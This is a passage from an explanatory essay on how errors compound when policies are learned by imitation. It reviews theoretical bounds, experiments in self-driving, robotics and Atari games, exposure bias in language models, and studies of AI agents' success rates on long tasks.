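A clerk whose choices vary is harder to learn from, even if the model can represent her exactly. Suppose that at the first step she chooses between two procedures with equal probability, and that one of them adds 1 more to the total penalty at every step. After 10,000 recordings, the model's estimate of the 50 per cent probability is typically off by half a percentage point. This changes the expected total penalty by about 0.5 on a task of 100 steps and by about 5 on a task of 1,000 steps. Keeping the change to 0.5 on the longer task takes a million recordings, which is a hundred times the data for a task ten times as long.

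Foster and colleagues show that this pattern is general. When each step can cost up to 1, the extra cost under log loss for a varied demonstrator is about T × √(K/N). This cost is linear in T, but the number of recordings needed to hold it constant grows with T². They prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even by questioning the demonstrator. With a consistent demonstrator, the number of recordings needs to grow only in proportion to T.

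Rajaraman and colleagues had proved a seemingly better result, an average extra cost of about S × T² × ln(N)/N even for varied demonstrators. This falls roughly as 1/N rather than 1/√N. The two results are consistent because the average is taken over many possible sets of recordings. In the example, half of all assistants would overuse the cheaper procedure and half the more expensive one, so gains and losses cancel in the average, but not for an employer who trains only one assistant.

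The damage is smaller if no single choice has lasting consequences. Foster and colleagues use a stricter version of μ that also counts actions better than the demonstrator's usual ones. If this version stays small as tasks get longer, the imitator falls short of the demonstrator by about √(T × K/N) once N is large, and the number of recordings needed grows only in proportion to T. This slower growth applies when a clerk varies the order in which she fills in fields, but not when she chooses between two procedures and the choice sets the course of the whole task.

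### Steering wheels and mouse movements

The results so far count each action as right or wrong. This works for menu choices and typed words, but not for actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle, because an imitator will almost never match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives an example in which the average distance from the correct action shrinks as 1/N, yet 100 per cent of actions still fail to match exactly. A bound based on exact matches is useless in such a case, so the analysis has to track how small deviations develop.

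Suppose a fraction a of any deviation remains after each step, and the imitator adds a new error of size 1 at each step, always in the same direction. The table shows the total deviation summed over all steps.

| Deviation left after one step | Total over 100 steps | Total over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 910 | 1,910 |
| a = 1 | 5,050 | 20,100 |
| a = 1.05 | 52,811 | about 7.3 million |

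Doubling the task's length roughly doubles the total in the top row and quadruples it in the middle row. In the bottom row, it multiplies the total by 137. A system is *stable* if the effect of a disturbance dies away at a steady rate, as in the top row.

Error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even when the machine is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove this in *Pitfalls*. In their examples, any imitator of a common, simple kind has an error in use of at least about 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. With a training error of 0.001 and no other constants, 1.05^T × 0.001 reaches 1 after about 142 steps.

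This happens because a correction that steadies one machine can destabilise another. For example, a slider might return halfway to the centre by itself at each step, while an operator adds a push equal to 0.6 of the deviation. If the push acts towards the centre, a tenth of the deviation remains, on the other side. If the slider's wiring is reversed, the same push makes the deviation grow by a factor of 1.1 at each step. The operator knows the wiring, but in the paper's construction the recordings don't show the learner which of two machines it has, and each expert's policy is unstable on the other's machine. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would imitate either expert poorly, and whatever the learner does to fit the recordings destabilises one of the two machines.

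The growth rate therefore depends on whether the machine is stable under the *learned* policy. If it is, and the policy responds smoothly to changes in state, the extra cost is at most a constant, independent of T, times the total error over the expert's run. If the machine's dynamics are known, the learner can be restricted to policies that keep the machine stable, but the recordings alone aren't enough to check stability.

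The lower bound covers policies that respond smoothly, look only at the current state and have the same amount of randomness in every state. Imitators that commit to several actions at a time, or whose randomness changes with the state, can do better. Behavioural cloning also avoids exponential growth when the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path. But if the machine being controlled may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

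### Rounding and stiffness

Engineers often avoid having to match continuous actions exactly by rounding each action to one of a finite set of values, which a model can then predict like a word. This rounding, called quantization, introduces an error that more data can't remove, because even a perfectly trained model executes the rounded action. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the rounded policy is smooth, in the sense that a small change of state changes the probabilities of the rounded actions only slightly.

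A perfectly consistent operator can violate that condition, since a tiny change of state may switch the rounded action from one value to the next with certainty. If a person's hand varies a little, the probabilities of the two values change gradually. The variation that slows learning under log loss may therefore help here. Cao and Xie show that ordinary smoothness, where similar states lead to similar actions, isn't enough to rule out exponential growth.

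Stability can also depend on settings outside the learned policy. In many robot arms, the policy outputs a target position and a controller turns it into force. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) studies two of the controller's settings: stiffness, which is how hard it pulls the arm towards the target, and damping, which is how strongly it resists motion. In a simplified one-joint model, the variance of the position error is proportional to stiffness divided by damping, so halving the stiffness and doubling the damping cuts the variance to a quarter.

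Seo's upper bound on the chance of failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by how much the controller amplifies errors. Comparing settings by loss alone may therefore lead to the wrong choice, because a setting with twice the loss but a quarter of the amplification has the better guarantee. Seo assumes that the system is stable near the demonstrated path and that errors are independent and average zero. State drift tends to produce errors that persist in one direction, and to cover these Seo has to assume a larger error, which loosens the bound.

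### Which assumptions does a person meet?

Recoverability and stability depend mainly on the task and the learned policy, and an employer can improve both, for example by adding an undo button. Parameter sharing is a choice about the model. The remaining assumptions concern the demonstrator, and human demonstrators meet few of them. People aren't consistent or optimal, and they visit recovery states only as often as they make mistakes.

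In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues point out that a person steering around an obstacle chooses left or right and sticks to it. Her next action depends on her earlier ones, so a policy based only on the current state may not fully describe her behaviour. Their analysis allows for this and almost any other pattern of variation, but it requires low-level controllers that pull the robot back towards each demonstrated path, and an imitator that learns to choose among those controllers. Under these conditions, the error in use grows only polynomially. Office software has no close counterpart to such controllers, though a form that rejects impossible entries provides a little of the same correction.

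A person's policy is never exactly realizable either. No model can represent it exactly, and some of what she acts on, such as a phone call or her own fatigue, never reaches the recordings. Statisticians call this misspecification, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how log loss behaves under it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the gap between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole runs, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. They ask how much larger the gap from the clerk's policy can be for the trained policy than for the best policy the model can represent.

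With log loss, the trained policy's squared distance from the clerk can exceed the best available policy's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to T, the number of steps. Suppose the best available policy is at a squared distance of 0.0001. Leaving out constants, training can return a policy at 0.01 for a task of 100 steps and at 0.1 for a task of 1,000, even with unlimited recordings. If each finished run gets a score between 0 and 1, a policy's average score can fall short of the clerk's by up to the square root of its squared distance. The shortfall can therefore be as large as 0.01 for the best policy, 0.1 for the trained one at 100 steps and 0.32 at 1,000.

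In the worst case the factor is infinite. Suppose a model can represent only two policies. One copies the clerk perfectly, except that it gives zero probability to something she does once in a million actions. The other is a poor copy that gives every action some probability. If the rare action appears even once in the training data, the good copy's log loss is infinite, so training picks the poor one. Foster and colleagues find that log loss stays independent of T under a stricter condition, that the model must contain a policy that never gives far too little probability to what the demonstrator does.

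Rohatgi and colleagues fix the infinite case by smoothing the loss, which requires the demonstrator's action probabilities. A clerk can't supply these, although a program could. Even with smoothing, a factor of about T remains, and they prove that it remains for any objective that adds up a loss step by step, including those of interactive methods. A different kind of estimator reduces the factor to a constant but requires solving a much harder optimisation problem. For a simplified class of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better than the step-by-step methods, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

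The linear guarantee for consistent, realizable demonstrators therefore doesn't apply to a model of a human clerk. The rows for varied and unrealizable demonstrators in the table below describe the clerk better. In the table, the cost per step is at most 1 unless noted, and the growth rates omit constants and logarithms of N.

| Assumptions | Extra cost or error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each step, unknown dynamics, with or without questions | S × T²/N | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 |
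| The same with known dynamics and a consistent demonstrator | S × T^1.5/N | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2021 |
| Unrealizable demonstrator who visits every state the imitator reaches | smaller of T × C × μ × ε and T²ε | Spencer and colleagues |
| Realizable and consistent demonstrator, log loss, shared parameters | T × K/N | Foster and colleagues |
| The same with a varied demonstrator | T × √(K/N) | Foster and colleagues |
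| The same with a varied demonstrator and no choice with lasting effects | √(T × K/N) for large N | Foster and colleagues |
| Unrealizable demonstrator, any step-by-step loss | squared distance of the best policy × T, at least, in the worst case | Rohatgi and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, smooth learned policy that keeps the system stable | constant × summed error on the expert's run | *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* |
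| Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, simple smooth imitator | training error × 1.05^T, at least, in the worst case, up to a ceiling | *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* |
| Rounded actions, stable system, smooth action probabilities | learning error plus a rounding error polynomial in T | Cao and Xie |

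## Do cloned policies drift in driving, games and robotics?

Engineers encountered drift about twenty years before Ross and Bagnell proved their bound. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle on public roads using camera and laser range data. Spencer and colleagues credit him with being the first to observe that an imitator's own actions change the situations it encounters. Later teams that trained cars on human driving had to account for the same problem in their designs.

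### Cars that would have left the road

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network from the chipmaker NVIDIA that steered a car using a single front camera. The team reports collecting about 72 hours of driving by people, whom it asked to stay attentive but otherwise drive as usual. They write that this data is not enough by itself, because the network must learn to recover from mistakes or the car will slowly drift off the road.

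The team therefore created the missing examples. They mounted an extra camera on each side of the central one. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, explains that these cameras recorded what the central camera would have seen if the car had moved sideways in its lane. Software produced further shifts and rotations. The engineers then paired each altered image with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds, although nobody had driven that correction. People wander a little in their lane, so the recordings already contained small corrections, but evidently these weren't large enough for the team's purposes. The engineers drew the shifts from a distribution with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers.

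On a typical drive in New Jersey, the finished system steered about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. If each human takeover lasts six seconds, as the team assumed when scoring simulated drives, that is about one takeover every five minutes. Bojarski and colleagues don't report a drive by a network trained without the altered images, so their warning about drift rests on engineering judgement rather than measurement.

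*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, came closer to testing whether more data would solve the problem. It used 30 million examples of expert driving on real roads, or about 60 days of continuous driving, 20 times NVIDIA's 72 hours. The network also had an easier task, because it was given an overhead map of the road and nearby vehicles instead of camera images. Pure imitation still failed. On a narrow street, for example, the model would hit a parked car or get stuck behind it when there was room to pass.

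Bansal and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate once the model's output determines its next input. Their remedy resembled NVIDIA's. They moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve. They deliberately let some of the altered paths run into other vehicles, because the recordings contained no collisions. The network learned to avoid collisions through a separate penalty.

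The failure with the parked car is ambiguous evidence of compounding error, since the model may have failed simply because passing manoeuvres are rare in the data. Both explanations have the same underlying cause, though. Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so even 60 days of their driving contains few examples of how to get out of it.

### Copying the symptom instead of the cause

Some failures look like drift but have a different cause. Waymo's network received the car's recent path as an input, and in training that path came from an expert. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a network may learn to stop for a stop sign only when the path shows the car already slowing down. When driving by itself, it would then never start to slow down. The team removed the past path from half the training examples to force the network to use other clues.

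de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the problem its name. *Causal confusion* occurs when a model bases its actions on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. Their illustration is a car with a brake light on the dashboard. A model that can see the light learns to brake when it is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well and is useless on the road.

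An invoice assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose returning an invoice takes the clerk ten actions, and a banner reading "return in progress" appears after the first. A model that relies on the banner predicts nine of the ten actions correctly in recordings held out from training. When it acts on its own, it never takes the first action, so the banner never appears and all ten actions are wrong.

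To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators to copy programs that performed simple control tasks and played Atari video games. One imitator received the usual information, and another also received the previous action. Both predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but the second needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the first, or never did. In Pong, the second had a lower prediction loss but a worse score. The researchers then trained a network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the one that scored best. On Pong and one other game, this recovered the performance lost by adding the previous action.

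They also reproduce figures from an earlier study of simulated driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, but don't specify whether a person or a program supplied the demonstrations. Adding the car's past positions to the model's input lowered the loss on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the model drove in the game, the average distance fell from 269 to 145 in the study's units and the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though there was wide variation around both averages.

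Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. In these experiments the model can observe everything that affects the demonstrator's choice, so enough varied data would lead cloning to the right policy. They argue that the problem is ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the model's errors are concentrated in a few states that its own actions then make common. The banner example fits their account. The model is always wrong when a return is due and no banner is showing, and that state accounts for one in ten of the clerk's actions during a return but all ten of the assistant's. They accept that if a cause were missing from the recordings, even unlimited data might not be enough. Their explanation is therefore more convincing for the simple control tasks than for the clerk, who acts on phone calls and other things that the recordings leave out.

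The dispute also affects the choice of remedy. If copying the previous action is the problem, an engineer can hide that action from the model. But memory can also help, as it did on the hammer task of Mandlekar and colleagues, so *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets only the copying and lets the model keep its history. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem, and uses records of where people looked to steer the model towards the right parts of an image.

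### Noise left over from training

A cloned policy can also fail because of when its training stopped. Engineers usually train a network on small random batches of data, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so its parameters keep shifting slightly even after the loss has levelled off. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) examines how the resulting errors grow when a model acts on the results of its own output, in experiments on simulated robots, text generation and simple linear systems.

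Foster and colleagues cloned a trained network that controls Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and tested the policy at different points in training. When they trained with squared error, some versions from the same run had nearly the same held-out loss but earned quite different rewards. With log loss, the held-out loss predicted the reward much better.

An engineer who tests only one checkpoint from a training run could easily blame a lack of recovery data for poor performance that came from training noise. Testing several checkpoints from the same run helps to separate the two causes, because missing recovery data should hurt most of them, while training noise should hurt only some.

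### Benchmarks where cloning works

Foster and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether imitation gets worse as tasks get longer. They varied task length from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, and scaled rewards so that the demonstrator's average total stayed at 1. The demonstrators were trained networks that always made the same choice in a given state, and each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator.

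On Walker2d, the imitator's shortfall stayed roughly flat as the task grew longer. On BeamRider it shrank, possibly because a recording ten times as long contains ten times as many examples.

A flat line here still means that the unscaled loss grows in proportion to T. A 5 per cent shortfall equals 2.5 steps of reward on a 50-step task and 25 steps on a 500-step task. If the per-step error had stayed fixed and the loss had grown with the square of T, the scaled shortfall would have risen tenfold from 50 to 500 steps, but nothing close to that increase occurred.

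The shortfall did rise slightly with length in a third task, in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles and a crash ends the run. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complicated on longer roads. Their measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, also rose modestly.

Spencer and colleagues got similarly good results from cloning on seven standard control tasks, but drew a different conclusion. For each task, they trained a program by reinforcement learning, recorded 25 of its runs, and cloned it from those runs. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

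| Task | Trained program | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

Ant, a four-legged robot, was the only task where the clone lost as much as a fifth of the score, and results there varied widely between runs. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding that engineers see in real systems, because the model can represent the demonstrator and receives all the information it needs. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. This weakens the evidence for causal confusion on the simple control tasks, but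 doesn't affect the driving results.

They recommend benchmarks where the demonstrator and the learner have different kinds of policy, and where researchers measure disagreement with the demonstrator in the states the learner reaches. The first condition is always met when a person teaches a network.

### What happens to one small error

A policy's success rate depends on both how often it errs and what happens afterwards. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) isolates the effect of errors by adding them on purpose. Action chunking means having a robot commit to several actions at a time. Goyal, an independent researcher, studied 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, using a mix of human and generated demonstrations.

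Goyal's test starts from a recorded state. He adds a small random error to the arm's next movement, about as large as a trained policy's typical error, and replays the remaining actions unchanged. He measures the gap between this run and the original at each step and fits a rate at which the gap grows or shrinks. He labels the state "growing" if the fitted rate would at least double the gap over the window and "shrinking" if it would at least halve it, provided the rate is clearly distinguishable from random variation. He labels all other states "unresolved".

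The table shows the four tasks with demonstrations by skilled human operators. The first three columns of figures use a 24-step window.

| Task | Shrinking | Unresolved | Growing | Growing over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Move a can | 2.9% | 82.0% | 15.1% | 60.6% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.5% | 70.6% | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| Hang a tool | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |

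States where the error shrank were rare on all 12 tasks, making up no more than 5.5 per cent of the recorded states over 24 steps. But most states were unresolved, so the result doesn't show that errors usually explode. The length of the window affects how a state is classified, because the gap typically opens quickly and then levels off. An error that doubles within eight steps and stays doubled counts as growing in the short window and as unresolved in the long one.

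This pattern fits neither of the simple cases in the theory, because steady exponential growth would not level off and the gap would close in a stable system. Goyal also found that the rate varied widely between states in the same task, whereas the guarantees he was testing assume a single rate.

Replaying fixed actions gives the robot no chance to respond, so Goyal repeated the test with trained policies that chose a new action at every step. States where the error shrank remained rare, with 3 to 88 per task compared with hundreds of others. Where an error had clearly grown during replay, letting the policy respond often stopped the growth but almost never made the error clearly shrink. The policies had learned what to do along the demonstrated path but had not reliably learned how to return to it.

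The test measures the distance between two runs, and a difference may not mean the policy failed, since an arm can pick up a cube by a slightly different route. The test also adds only one error at a time, so it doesn't measure how repeated errors combine. The work is a preprint based entirely on simulation.

### What changes when the demonstrator is a person

The results most favourable to cloning come from experiments in which the expert was a trained network and the imitator was a network that could represent it. Foster and colleagues chose this setup to match the conditions of their theorem. A human driver or clerk doesn't meet those conditions, so a flat curve on Walker2d is weak evidence of how an imitator of a person would do on longer tasks.

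Studies of policies that imitate people suggest that drift comes from a shortage of recovery data. NVIDIA and Waymo both had skilled drivers, but both had to create artificial examples of getting back on course. Goyal's policies for the four tasks in the table learned from skilled operators and rarely cancelled an error. None of these studies varied the task length, T, using human demonstrations, so they show that policies imitating people drift, but not whether the total error grows with T, T² or at some other rate.

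Some of the difficulty comes from the robot and the task, regardless of who demonstrates. Goyal tested the square-nut task with human recordings and with recordings that software had generated by adapting human ones. Replayed errors grew in 27.9 per cent of states in the human recordings and 29.8 per cent in the generated ones, as one would expect if the arm and the nut largely determine whether errors grow. The demonstrator matters more for how the policy responds to an error, because the policy can learn a correction only if the data contain one.

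For office work, an employer could measure the missing growth rate fairly cheaply by having the assistant process invoices of different lengths in a test copy of the software. A clerk would mark the first wrong action in each run and count the wasted actions after it. If the average number of wasted actions after a first error stayed the same on longer invoices, the errors would be recoverable in practice. If it rose in proportion to the number of steps remaining, the assistant would be close to the quadratic case.

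## Do language models drift when they continue from their own output?

A firm building an invoice assistant today would probably start from a large language model, which generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in human-written text. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that the training losses for next-token prediction and behavioural cloning differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect what the model learns.

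Text is simpler than office software in that we already know how an action changes the state: it adds a token to the end. But the model always predicts the next token of a human text during training, whereas in use it continues from tokens it has produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, since training exposes the model only to human text. It is a form of covariate shift, and here too the learner causes the shift.

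### Does the error accumulate?

Arora and colleagues tested for drift in a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each one to a maximum length of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, stood in for the human author. At each point in the generated text, they measured how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed.

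The total error grew faster than the length of the text, and Arora and colleagues call the growth near-quadratic. When the model drew each token at random according to its own probabilities, the total was 39 per cent higher than if the error rate had stayed at its level on real articles. When it always took the most probable token, the total was 61 per cent higher, and in one example the text kept repeating the same sentence about a naval blockade. The 39 per cent figure is fairer for a model that imitates people, because people don't always write the most predictable word.

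Both figures are small compared with the worst case. Over 500 tokens, the worst-case total, T²ε, is 500 times Tε, whereas the measured total was about 1.4 times Tε. Errors made later errors only slightly more likely. The usual test on held-out text still did not detect this effect. Its results correlated almost perfectly with the per-step error (0.9997) but much less with the accumulated error per token (0.40).

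He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, concluded that the problem may be overestimated. They trained a language model on Wikipedia and had it continue openings written by people and openings it had written itself. If exposure bias is serious, the continuations of human text should be better, and the gap should widen as the opening gets longer. The gap in automatic quality scores was about 1 per cent or less, and it stayed about that size as the openings grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters also scored the continuations from 0 to 5. After 60-token openings, quality averaged 3.61 with human openings and 3.59 with the model's own, and fit with the opening averaged 3.93 and 3.80.

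He and colleagues then damaged the human openings on purpose. When they shuffled the words, intact openings had an advantage of 6 to 10 per cent over shuffled ones, but it shrank as the model kept writing. They call the model's ability to return to normal text *self-recovery*.

The two results are closer than they look. If the 39 per cent excess built up steadily over about 500 tokens, it would have reached about 5 per cent after 60. He and colleagues ran a similar test, with one model standing in for the human author, and found gaps of about 1 to 3 per cent at lengths of 20 to 60 tokens. But they saw no upward trend, even with openings of 100 tokens, so some disagreement remains. In simplified text-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's performance was largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear than in their walking and video game tests.

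Neither method shows how a person would continue a strange text. The stand-in author is itself a model trained on ordinary text, so its predictions are least reliable where the imitator has drifted furthest. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored the preceding text would easily pass their test.

Self-recovery in this sense also matters less for a clerk's work than for an encyclopaedia article. After a shuffled opening about an air force officer, the model wrote a fairly fluent passage about a wing commander, which was enough for a good score. An assistant that enters the wrong amount on an invoice and then writes a fluent approval email has recovered in the same sense, but the invoice is still wrong.

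### When the model's own action counts as evidence

In the earlier example, the clerk approved 2 per cent of mismatched invoices. Suppose she approved them only after phoning the supplier and confirming the amount, and that the recordings don't include her calls. An assistant that copies her perfectly will also approve 2 per cent of mismatched invoices, but it will pick them at random. It must then enter a reason on the form. In the recordings, the reason given for such an approval is always "confirmed by phone", so the assistant enters that, although nobody phoned the supplier.

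*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this kind of mistake a *delusion*, in which the agent treats its own action as evidence about the task. The clerk's approval of a mismatched invoice is evidence that she made the call, but the assistant's approval is evidence only of a random draw. Training on recordings doesn't teach a model to distinguish the two cases, because every action in the recordings was the clerk's.

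The assistant in this example makes no measurable error, because its probabilities match the clerk's at every step, given what the recordings contain. The T²ε bound still holds, because its error is defined over the clerk's full state, which includes the phone call. The employer can't measure that error from the recordings.

Delusions arise only when there is a hidden cause of this sort. If the firm logged the calls, the assistant could see that none had taken place. *Shaking the foundations* notes that many tasks may not suffer much from the problem. Where hidden causes matter, the remedy is to treat the agent's actions as interventions, so that the agent learns about the situation only from the consequences of its actions. This requires either a causal model of the task or a teacher who supplies the right action at the points the agent reaches.

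### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models long tasks along with the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that failures would come from execution. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal in such tasks. If errors are independent, a model with 99 per cent accuracy at each step completes 69 steps without an error in half of all runs. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it completes 693 steps without an error equally often.

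But models became more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes, so the errors weren't independent. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. Larger models were no less prone to it, but letting a model generate reasoning before each answer, often called thinking, reduced it.

Even perfect cloning could produce this effect. A page of human arithmetic with three mistakes on it probably comes from a careless author, so an accurate predictor of human text should predict a fourth. If the mistakes were the model's own, this would be a delusion in the sense above, because the model would be treating its own slips as evidence of a hidden cause, the author's carelessness. Sinha and colleagues found that size alone doesn't help, which fits this explanation, since a larger model should be better at picking up such patterns.

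Suppose a model makes errors at 1 per cent of steps in a clean transcript and at 5 per cent once the transcript contains an error. Over 100 steps, it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, it makes about 46 errors instead of 10, so a task ten times longer has nearly 19 times as many errors. On still longer tasks, errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, because almost every run is already at the higher rate. They would keep growing faster than the number of steps only if the rate kept rising with each new error.

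Something similar may happen in conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated conversations with 15 language models on six kinds of task. The models performed 39 per cent worse on average when the details of an instruction emerged over several turns than when they got the complete instruction at the start. Most of the loss came from less reliable results, and a smaller part came from a decline in the models' best performance. Laban and Hayashi also report that models that go wrong early in a conversation don't recover.

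Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what the user intends and what the model takes the user to mean. They report that a method aimed at this gap recovers much of the lost performance. The original comparison can't separate the two explanations, because it changes both when the model receives information and how much of its own output it reads. A cleaner test of drift would keep the user's messages fixed and replace only the model's earlier replies, with either correct or faulty ones.

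### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

If early errors make later ones more likely, an AI agent's risk of failure should rise as a task goes on. Much of the public data on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A task's length is the time people take to complete it, and an agent's 50 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is shorter.

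Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If h is its 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of t minutes is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Success falls to 80 per cent at t = 0.322h, so the 50 per cent horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon for every agent.

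Ord's two horizons for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives about 289 and 27 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fits success curves for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and the steepness of each curve gives the ratio between that model's two horizons. All four agents were evaluated with an older version of METR's tests.

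| Agent | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.7 |

Three of the four agents are fairly close to the prediction, but Opus 4.5 is more than three times too high. Its estimate is very uncertain, since METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for its 50 per cent horizon on these tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, both horizons come from a single fitted curve, so their ratio shows only how steep that curve is. The newest agents are even harder to test, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

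Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted curves with an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls during the task. He found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents, which corresponds to a ratio of 6.6, and about 0.37 for people, which corresponds to a ratio of 21.

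The curve could mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, which is the opposite of compounding error, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task, yet the overall 50 per cent horizon is 49 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon is about 7 minutes, a ratio of 6.8. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. METR's results suggest that the mixture is real, since GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails on another third.

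Zhao proves that fitting the kinds of curves METR and Hamilton used cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within a task, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If the failure rate within each task is constant, a model is exactly as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a 30-minute task as on one run of a 60-minute task of the same kind. This holds even if tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If double successes on the shorter tasks are more common than single successes on the longer ones, the failure rate must be rising within at least some tasks.

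Zhao tested more than 600 combinations of agent and analysis method, and none clearly showed a falling rate. For the five strongest agents on METR's older tests, runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate. On the newer tests, they did so for three agents out of five. When Zhao used all pairs of runs on the newer tests but kept only tasks on which METR had timed people, the results didn't point to a rising rate for any of the ten strongest agents. Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that errors compound, because the difficulty of tasks for an agent may grow faster than the time they take a person.

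METR's pass-or-fail scores don't record when a run first went wrong or how much damage followed, so they can't show whether the total damage from errors grows with T or T². Researchers could settle this by observing the same task step by step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for 20-step episodes, estimating the chance that an agent ends the episode at each step given that it hasn't ended it yet.

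These agents aren't pure imitators. Developers first train them on human text, then use reinforcement learning to reward successful runs, so the agents practise in states that their own actions lead to, including those that follow mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. A model trained only to copy a clerk wouldn't get that practice, so it could do considerably worse on long tasks.

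### Training on the model's own output

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to train a language model on its own output. He and colleagues tested an earlier method, ScratchGAN, which trains a text generator against a second network that tries to tell generated text from real text. On most of their measurements, ScratchGAN's predictions were better after its own text than after text from the data, so exposure bias had disappeared or even reversed. But the ScratchGAN paper reports that the model still performed worse overall than one trained in the usual way, and removing the mismatch between training and use doesn't help much if the model is worse to begin with.

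A more recent method is *on-policy distillation*. The model being trained, called the student, generates a text or carries out a task. At each step, a second model, the teacher, gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. As in DAgger, the student is trained on the states it actually reaches, but the corrections come from a model instead of a person.

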